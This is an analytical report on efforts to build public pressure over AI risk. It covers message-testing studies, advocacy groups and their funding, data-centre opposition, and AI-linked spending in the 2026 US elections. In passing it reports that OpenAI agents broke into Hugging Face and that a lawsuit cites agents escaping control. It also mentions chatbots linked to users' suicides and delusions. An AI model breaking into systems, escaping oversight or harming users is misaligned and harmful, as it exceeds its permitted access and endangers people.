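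Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, whose scores varied least from message to message, and then those about weapons of mass destruction. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. The study's summary says that existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

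The ranking is good evidence that Americans found these jobs messages more compelling than these extinction messages, but it can't show how much the difference would matter in practice. Suppose 30 percent of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 29 percent after reading about extinction. Extinction would still rank far behind if nearly everybody found the jobs message slightly more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues present the test as measuring which messages would make people act, but nobody in it signed a petition or contacted a legislator. The test also lacked a control group that saw no message, so it can't show whether any of the themes made people more willing to act.

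Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Different messages about extinction might also have done better.

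Two further findings complicate the advice to talk about work rather than catastrophe. The theme of an attack with weapons of mass destruction, which would be a catastrophe, did better than both inequality and mental health. People may respond better to a catastrophe when they can picture how it would happen. And in focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. So people can find a message compelling and still see the problem as theirs to solve alone.

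Trippenbach and colleagues hope that a public formed around everyday harms would also reduce catastrophic risk. Outrage over a chatbot linked to a teenager's suicide might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which regulators could later apply to more dangerous systems. They accept that such campaigns could instead win only age limits or parental controls. That is a serious weakness, because an age limit doesn't stop a company from training a system it can't control.

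### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages to three habits of mind, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these habits shape how people respond to AI. The message test measured which messages people preferred but not why, so its results could be right even if all three explanations were wrong.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death. It draws on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s and which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview. A large replication project published in 2022 failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic effects. Also, if reminders of death put people off, the themes of children and weapons of mass destruction should both have done worse than they did. In the focus groups,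 people discussing children repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, American teenagers whose families blame chatbots for their suicides, and weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind.

Another proposed habit is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. A quantity that doubles every four months is eight times as large after one year and 512 times as large after three. Someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year will predict that it is only 22 times as large after three. Experiments have found this mistake even among educated people, and it may well make rapid progress in AI seem implausible. But disbelief is only part of the problem, because most of the voters in The Argument's survey who thought extinction was likely still ranked other issues higher.

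The third explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they connect it with themselves, and nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover. This explanation best fits the success of the messages about jobs and children, although the original research was about memory, not political action. The fit is still imperfect, because people aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to these messages, though many of them must have retired, and non-parents ranked children second. Concern for others, or the ease of picturing a victim, may explain these answers better than concern for oneself.

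### Whether warnings of extinction persuade people

An event at Harvard University provides some evidence that arguments about extinction can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience on 11 March. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

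Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 of the about 180 attendees. The median estimate rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

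| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed most, which is encouraging for advocates, but there were only 15 newcomers. The audience was also very unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before the talk was already about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The experiment had no comparison group, and people answered the second survey immediately after an hour with the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. It therefore shows that a long talk to a sympathetic audience can raise people's estimates, at least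 briefly. Nobody checked whether audience members later joined or paid for anything.

People who favour warning about extinction can also point to an October 2026 poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Common Dreams reports that 65, 61 and 60 percent in the three states, including majorities of Republicans in each, agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity. But the phrase "could eventually" makes the statement easy to agree with, and the pollster Data for Progress ran the survey with Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that wants strong regulation of AI and so has a stake in the answer. About 85 percent were concerned about AI companies and their executives spending money to influence the elections, so even in this poll the industry's political power troubled more people than extinction did.

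The three-state poll measured what people believed, while Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages people preferred, so the results don't contradict each other. Somebody can believe that AI threatens humanity and still find a message about jobs more compelling. Neither study measured salience or action.

### An experiment that would help to decide

A better test would assign people at random to read about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, extinction, or something unrelated to AI. Each theme would need many messages by different writers, including some who believe in it, so that one bad sentence could not make the whole theme look weak. The researchers would then count what people did, such as writing to a legislator, giving money or attending a meeting. A month later, they would ask Gallup's question about the most important problem, without mentioning AI first.

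The experiment would have to be large because few people act on a message. If 2 percent of the comparison group wrote to a legislator and 3 percent of a group shown a message did, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would take 19,000 people, about 18 times as many as in the 2025 message test.

The researchers would also have to record which policy each person asked for. If messages about children produced the most letters, but nearly all of the letters demanded age limits, they would have built a public for child safety and not for catastrophic risk. Averages could also mislead, because Oliver and Marwell's critical mass consists of a few people who give a great deal. A message about extinction that bored most readers but led one in a thousand to volunteer every week might do more for a movement than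 a popular message about jobs. To find such people, the researchers would need to follow their subjects for a year or more and count the hours and money they give as well as their signatures.

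## Who has organised around AI, and who pays

Nobody has run that experiment, so campaigners have had to choose their messages without its results. By the end of 2026, groups ranging from bereaved parents' foundations to a confederation active in 17 countries were campaigning about AI. Most of the groups with large memberships took up the issue because of a present harm, such as the copying of an actor's voice. The groups that campaign mainly about catastrophic AI risk have grown quickly but are still small, and they get some of their money from people who work in the AI industry.

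### Campaigners against catastrophe

PauseAI began in 2023, when Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started organising small protests. It wants companies to stop developing AI of roughly human ability until effective regulation exists. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, the number of people volunteering doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The weekly number reached 681 in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

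Some volunteers give up a great deal, and these people form what Oliver and Marwell call the critical mass. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, who paused her astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester because she thinks AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She hands out leaflets and gives talks, and she helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's warning.

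AI safety protests have drawn small crowds. On 21 March 2026, protesters marched in San Francisco to ask AI companies to commit to a pause if all their rivals did the same. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* called it the largest AI safety protest in US history and put attendance at 200, compared with about 25 at earlier ones. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Michaël Trazzi, the main organiser, told Understanding AI that he had not tried to draw the biggest possible crowd because he wanted a demand that Anthropic employees could support.

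Trazzi had already tried this approach in September 2025, when he and another protester spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside the offices of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined, and he replied, "I think so." Trazzi counts the strike as a success, but Hassabis might have given the same answer without it.

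Crowds at AI protests did not visibly grow after the alarming news of the summer and autumn. In November, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to demand a treaty between the United States and China, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, although the organisers had also announced rallies in about 20 cities. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds of people marched in London that month and more than 300 in February. By comparison, the nuclear freeze campaign drew at least 750,000 people to New York in 1982.

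The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares's organisation, is trying to avoid small crowds by holding a march on Washington only if 100,000 people promise to come, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. This resembles the promise to refund contributions unless the full amount comes in, because nobody has to travel across the country to join a march that fails.

ControlAI, also founded in 2023, focuses on legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In Canada, one employee, Samuel Buteau, formed a cross-party group of MPs who signed a similar statement. Parliament then held hearings on superintelligence.

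Newer groups are trying to reach people who have never followed AI research:

- **Pull The Plug** is a British group that Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up at the end of 2025. It wants randomly chosen citizens to make binding decisions about AI. It has about 300 members, and its organisers told Formosa Deportiva that an anonymous person in the AI industry backs it. Pull The Plug's *About Us* says it also raises money from members, foundations and individuals.
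- **Humans in Control** is an American group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026. According to *Announcing Humans in Control*, it seeks a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, and hopes to make AI safeguards matter in the 2028 election.
- **Irreplaceable** is an American campaign that veterans of climate groups launched on 28 August 2026. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that it offered organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate student walkouts, which it planned for October at more than 100 colleges. It does not name its donors.

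### Parents, unions and performers

Parents have organised much as the founders of MADD did. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer, died, and set up the Blessed Mother Family Foundation to warn other families. A Texas family founded David's Legacy Foundation after their son's suicide in 2016. It first campaigned against online bullying and now also campaigns about AI. Such groups have few members, but legislators find it hard to ignore a parent who testifies about their child.

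Professional campaigners work alongside the parents. The Heat Initiative, an American child-safety group, started in 2023 with a $2 million advertising campaign that urged Apple to detect images of child abuse in its online storage. The movement for children's online safety has had outside money, but its bereaved families had a reason to act before any donor arrived.

Unions already had members and dues. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 American actors and other performers. It went on strike for 118 days in 2023 and won a contract that requires film and television studios to obtain performers' consent, and pay them, before making digital copies of them. In an indicative ballot held by Britain's performers' union, Equity, in December 2025, 99 percent of those who voted said they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure protection from AI. Performers can pressure an employer by refusing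 to work, which does not require public support or a patron.

Large unions can also accept money from AI companies without giving up their own position. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers, with about 1.8 million members, announced a $23 million programme to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight months later it endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement in favour of keeping people in charge of AI. Other signatories include SAG-AFTRA, PauseAI, ControlAI and Garcia's foundation. A small group with one main donor would have risked more by signing something the donor disliked.

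### Neighbours of data centres

On 23 September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, a Michigan community of about 8,000, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre. Understanding AI reports that the commission, which normally had an audience of about three, had to find a larger room. More than a hundred people spoke against the plan, and the meeting continued until after two in the morning. The developer withdrew its application that December. More people spoke at the meeting than attended San Francisco's March protest, according to the lower estimates of the protest's attendance.

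The best-known national count of such groups comes from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It identified 142 activist groups in 24 American states between May 2024 and March 2025. The count is more than a year old and doesn't include the groups' sizes. Even if each had only 20 active members, the total would be 2,840, about 14 times the higher estimate of attendance in San Francisco.

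European opposition also began with land and buildings. In 2022, Meta dropped a plan for a very large data centre at Zeewolde in the Netherlands after local and national politicians turned against it. At least 21 data centres are planned in Scotland. The list of supporters of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity about a century old, has grown from 400 to 4,000. Formosa Deportiva reports that supporters study cooling systems and the electricity grid, and use freedom of information law to obtain documents.

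These campaigns are weak evidence of whether people want to prevent an AI catastrophe. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, which is also the reason American press reports cite most often for local opposition. Understanding AI considers the concern exaggerated, because data centres use little water compared with farms or factories. Higher electricity bills are a better-founded worry. People who stop a data centre may also lose interest in AI afterwards, and the company can build elsewhere.

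### Employees of AI companies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Another employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier", launched in July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatures. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* estimates that only a few thousand technical experts have the knowledge to pursue superintelligent AI. The signatories are not necessarily those experts, but employees have leverage that ordinary citizens lack.

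A signature does not commit anybody to further action, so organisers are trying to build more permanent organisations. Astral Codex Ten reports that Pamela Mishkin has started a Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff, and that Cassie Pritchard is trying to form a labour union focused on safety. Both hope to hold chief executives to their September promises to "pace the frontier". Free riding is a serious obstacle, because a person who refuses to work on a dangerous system may lose a well-paid job while colleagues carry on. A union could reduce the problem by organising workers to refuse together.

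### Grievances, patrons and existing members

Each of the theories of group formation explains some of these cases.

| Example | What came first | Could it act without its largest donor? |
|---|---|---|
| Howell Township's data-centre opponents | A planning application | Yes, since speaking at a meeting costs very little |
| Garcia's foundation | The death of a child | Yes, at least by testifying and speaking to other parents |
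| SAG-AFTRA | An existing union | Yes, because members pay dues and can strike |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Concern about their employers' work | Yes, by speaking out, refusing work or resigning |
| PauseAI | A founder and worried volunteers | Yes, though probably on a smaller scale |
| Irreplaceable | Experienced organisers and undisclosed donors | Only if students take over from the paid organisers |

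Truman's account of disturbances fits the data-centre disputes best, because the threat brought neighbours together directly. The Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's resignation were disturbances too, but much of the response went to existing groups. PauseAI had spent three years building an organisation that newly frightened people could join. It now has to train them, and Han's research suggests that a long list of volunteers is worth much less without people to coach them.

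Unions and the Scottish charity already had members when they took up AI, as Olson would have expected. Several groups concerned with catastrophic risk have instead relied on patrons, which fits Walker's work. Some of these patrons earn their money from the industry the groups want to restrain.

Critics say that paid campaigns only imitate a popular movement. Protos, which is hostile to the Irreplaceable campaign, reports that one of the campaign's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation with links to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of the work on AI safety. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, makes a similar charge against another campaign, Humans First, saying that its original incorporators worked at the same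 centre. Humans First later chose a Republican activist as its chair and decided to recruit only conservatives, and its progressive staff left to form a separate organisation.

The criticism is justified where donors are secret, because the public cannot judge their motives. Paying organisers is common among movements, however. A more useful test is whether unpaid people keep turning up and eventually have some say in what the group demands.

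### Is grassroots work short of money?

Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates has an obvious interest in this claim, having founded Humans in Control, though Jon Warnow took over as its executive director in August. The article describes many grassroots organisations, but most wrote their own entries and nobody independently verified the claims.

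The available figures do show a large gap. Humans in Control asked for $75,000 as the ideal budget for a programme to organise students, according to Manifund's *Student organizing program for Humans in Control*. A third of it would pay for small grants to about ten campus groups. By contrast, a post entitled *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* lists these grants to research and training organisations in a single year:

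- Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, received $36.6 million.
- MATS, a research fellowship, received nearly $40 million.
- FAR.AI, a research organisation, raised more than $30 million from several funders.
- BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, received $25.6 million.

Redwood's grant alone was almost 490 times the cost of the student programme. The grants to Redwood, MATS and BlueDot came from Coefficient Giving, a large foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

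American tax law is part of the explanation. A donor can deduct a gift to a 501(c)(3) charity from taxable income, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation has much more political freedom, but gifts to it are not deductible. For somebody who pays 40 percent tax on their last dollar of income, a $100 gift to the charity costs $60 after tax, the same as a $60 gift to the 501(c)(4). The post *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that the smaller gift would do more good. By its count, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) group working on AI safety spent $310,000.

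That comparison sets one group against a whole industry, whose companies also lobby about tax and competition. It also leaves out election spending. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major force in election spending by October. Some advocacy groups already have patrons. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* notes that Encode, a youth-led group, received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks. The same discussion says that the Secure AI Project would welcome gifts of any size because many individual donors would demonstrate broad support, which a large cheque from one foundation can't do.

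The gap also doesn't show what another dollar would achieve. Ten campus groups could not sensibly spend $36 million. Gates thinks there is probably little time left to slow AI down, but also that grassroots work and turning money into results both take time. If both views are right, a new group might use its grant to train volunteers and be ready to influence an election only after the decisions it cares about have been made.

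More money for AI policy advocacy may soon arrive. In *The Flood*, published in July, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht argued that employees of leading AI developers would become very rich when their companies sold shares to the public, and that many would want to spend money on better AI policy. But Washington had only a handful of advocacy organisations ready to receive it, and they had similar ideas about tactics. Leicht feared that giving all the money to those few would provoke a backlash, and he wanted donors to build a wider range of groups first.

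### Research, expert advocacy or a mass movement

Some people who want more advocacy want it from experts rather than crowds. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that governments and companies are failing to adopt safety practices that researchers have already worked out. It cites an estimate of 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance and proposes one advocate for every researcher, or even three. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, and the writer tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

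The essay's main targets are the 100 to 1,000 people who most influence AI policy worldwide, including ministers' advisers and senior journalists. By its estimate, most have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. In France, perhaps five people meet policymakers and journalists to discuss it. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

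The numbers make this strategy look feasible. The essay counts about 500 people worldwide who work on AI safety governance, excluding technical researchers. If the American ratio holds elsewhere, about 110 of them are advocates. Speaking to 1,000 influential people four times each would take 4,000 conversations, or roughly 37 for each advocate. No movement could reach millions of voters with so little effort. But persuading influential people is harder than arranging to speak with them, and the essay says that some officials have heard the argument and rejected it.

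Many civil society groups don't raise the subject either. The essay's search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI found that fewer than 1 percent explicitly mentioned risks to humanity's existence, although about 7 percent raised loss of control in some form. The writer says that think tanks often avoid naming the danger in public because they fear officials will stop listening.

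Leicht goes further and opposes building a popular movement at all. He told Transformer that he worried about explaining extinction to the "lowest common denominator". In his view, the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could damage both. It might also adopt demands that attract crowds, such as bans on data centres, and neglect catastrophic risks. Alex McCoy, who then led Humans First's work with the left, replied that Congress would legislate anyway, and that the constituencies that had organised would shape the result.

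Expert advocacy has produced results, but they have not been secure, as is often the case with policies without publics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with contributing to President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. President Trump cancelled the order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its law.

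Public alarm can also make the experts' work easier. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger Zvi, recounts that when Soares went to Washington in the autumn to meet one member of Congress, about six came in to ask how much time was left and what they should do. MIRI's years of developing its arguments were useful because the lawmakers needed somebody who could answer. But they came after the Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's resignation had put the subject in the news. Advocacy groups that already have members to mobilise would be better placed to keep lawmakers interested once the news changes.

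### Acting together

The different interests have begun to form coalitions. The Pro-Human AI Coalition says it has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its co-founders include Frank McCourt, an American billionaire, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The Alliance for Secure AI tries to reach conservatives. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Liron Shapira interviewed two of its supporters, Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, who are recruiting Republicans, parents and religious leaders. Brendan Steinhauser earlier helped build the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement.

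In November, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative, Irreplaceable's education fund and the consumer group Public Citizen sued five AI companies in San Francisco. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that the plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from developing and releasing new models. The complaint cites agents escaping control and executives' warnings of mass death. The Heat Initiative's chief executive supported the suit by citing harm that chatbots had already done to children. This is the best example so far of a group with a present grievance adopting a demand meant to prevent catastrophe, as Trippenbach and colleagues hoped. But a lawsuit needs only a few leaders to agree, so it does not show that parents in general would campaign for a freeze.

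Allied groups have found it harder to protest together. PauseAI and Pull The Plug jointly organised London's February march. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* found people there with concerns ranging from extinction to AI's effect on thinking, and estimated a peak attendance of 300, far more than the few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. But Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, complained that most of the speeches expressed a general left-wing dislike of technology companies. PauseAI's global organisation and its American counterpart, which share the same aim, also split acrimoniously in 2026.

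### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, he had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, had issued similar statements in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist.

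Many people with no connection to AI safety praised the attacker on social media. Transformer argued that a larger movement would give angry people something better to do. It noted that decades of warnings about climate change had not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. The comparison is encouraging, but it is loose because few climate campaigners predict that everyone will die within a few years.

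The groups still disagree about disruption that hurts nobody, whether lawful or unlawful. Pull The Plug's members interrupt industry events, and some previously blocked roads with climate groups. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, calls such direct action "extremely counterproductive" because AI companies could use it to portray the whole movement as criminal.

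## What the 2026 US elections showed

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted for a new Congress and many state governors, and dozens of towns voted on whether to restrict data centres. AI companies and their critics had both built large super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The elections therefore tested whether AI had reached the top of the ladder, where politicians gain or lose by how they handle an issue. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and campaigners for stricter AI rules claimed some of the credit.

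### Three networks and their money

Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, started in August 2025. It copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat critics and reward allies in both parties. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. In *The AI factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide, Gage (2026) identifies three blocs that spent substantial sums on candidates.

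| Bloc | Main donors | What it wants | How it campaigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | One light federal law that overrides state laws | Supported candidates in both parties |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers | Binding safety rules for the leading developers | Supported candidates in both parties |
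| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Less political power for AI companies | Mainly attacked candidates, most of them Republicans |

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of the second network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that none of this money could go to elections. But the nonprofit has given $24.3 million to three super PACs, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The restriction may matter little, because Anthropic's gift frees more of the other donors' money for campaigning.

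Transformer's campaign tracker had recorded $72.3 million of spending by 6 November, before the groups filed their final reports in December. The industry's side spent $27.9 million, and the two blocs that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Other counts are higher. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million. Federal records leave out advertising in state races, which explains part of the gap.

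The tracker may also have missed some of the industry's spending. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* puts Leading the Future's spending on the primaries alone at $27.4 million, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports another $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October. Together these exceed the tracker's total for the whole industry side. The supporters of regulation probably spent more, but by a smaller margin than the tracker shows. Elon Musk gave $486 million, mostly to help Republicans, which was far more than either side spent.

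### The contest over Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running in the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Bores had written the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for AI developers. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought that the attack helped Bores, who had been far behind in a crowded field. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* cites a lawyer at Encode, which favours stricter rules, as saying that he had been polling in single digits.

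The primary became the most expensive contest between the networks. Fortune (2026) reports that groups in favour of AI safety spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. In June he lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote with little help from AI companies. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores and told both companies that he would not take his cues from them.

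Leading the Future had kept Bores, a critic, out of Congress but had not replaced him with an ally. Its larger aim was to frighten other legislators, and the campaign against Bores may have hurt that aim more than it helped. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, three times what the campaign had cost. Few of these employees could vote in Manhattan, but they could embarrass a colleague whose money the group needed. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, also said he would not give again.

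### Wins, losses and a Democratic wave

Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First in November. By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway, and Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

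Leading the Future did badly in the races where it took risks. It lost House races in Montana and North Carolina. Committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who also lost. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, so her defeat was one of the year's biggest surprises.

The difficulty is that Republicans lost almost everywhere. The Straits Times' *Musk gave record $629 million to super PACs in US midterm elections* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) reports that Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine in the Senate, as voters punished Trump's party for the economy, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Only two of the 40 candidates with significant support from Musk won.

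Public First's results follow the same pattern. Its best-known Democrats won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written major AI laws in their states. Most of its Republicans lost, though the same network backed them. If voters had mainly rewarded candidates for supporting AI safety, its Democrats and Republicans should have done about equally well. In Florida's 25th district, the Democratic incumbent, whom Leading the Future had backed in his primary, beat the Republican challenger backed by Public First.

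Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with defeating all 11 of their targets. Those targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. The groups chose their targets, and nine of the ten were Republicans. If each of those nine had a 90 percent chance of losing anyway, the chance that all nine would lose is about 39 percent (0.9⁹) if the races were independent, and higher in practice because a national wave tends to defeat similar candidates together. The perfect record is therefore weak evidence that the groups' money changed any of the results.

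The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles who lost to a democratic socialist, so a swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance chose him because Leading the Future had supported him, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). His case fits the claim that industry money has become a liability, but voters may have preferred a more left-wing candidate for other reasons.

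Gage's guide also wrongly describes Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of the industry and counts the defeats of its three Senate candidates, in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, as losses for the industry. Miller and Morris, in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, describe the alliance as a conservative group that supports regulating AI. On that description, the three defeats were losses for supporters of regulation, and they add to the evidence that being a Republican mattered more than a candidate's position on AI.

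Voters often could not have known that a campaign had anything to do with AI. Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's money paid for one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also tailored their messages to each party, and none of the examples Koltai describes mentioned AI. In the spring, the Texas Tribune (2026) had found that most advertisements from AI super PACs did not mention it. A candidate who wins with such help owes the donors something, but the victory is not evidence of what voters think about AI.

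### Data centres on the ballot

The local ballot measures are easier to interpret, because each concerned a specific restriction. Voters in 10 states considered 41 of them in November and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Totals vary between trackers, partly because some cover the whole year. Ballotpedia counted 47 results for 2026, 46 of them in favour of limits, according to Chen's *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion* (2026).

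Many of the measures were milder than outright bans. Some applied only to sites that would draw more than 25 megawatts, and others lasted only 180 days. The measures also came from places where people already objected to data centers. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. The 40-to-1 result therefore doesn't mean that 98 percent of American towns would vote the same way, although polls suggest that most would.

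The measures nevertheless show an active public. More than half were citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article also cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, residents won without the patrons that other AI campaigns have needed.

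Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that on the same day the city voted two to one to ban data centres. The recall is the clearest electoral effect in the results because it followed a specific decision and did not depend on a national party's fortunes.

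The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people, where construction had begun less than a month after residents heard about the project. Campaigners gathered more than twice the signatures they needed for a measure that would have slowed such developments, but about three-quarters of voters rejected it. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that the mayor and the chamber of commerce had opposed the measure, and that a councilman feared the developer would move outside the town's boundaries and pay its taxes elsewhere. The ballot wording was so unhelpful that the campaign's own leader said he would have voted no. When a town can no longer prevent a data centre, its voters may prefer to secure the revenue from it.

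### What the exit polls measured

The most quoted figure about AI and the national vote comes from NBC's exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" in their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56 percent. The Free Press Journal, however, describes the question as covering both AI and data centres. The difference matters because a voter might care a great deal about chatbots but not about data centres. The question did not ask about catastrophe under either description.

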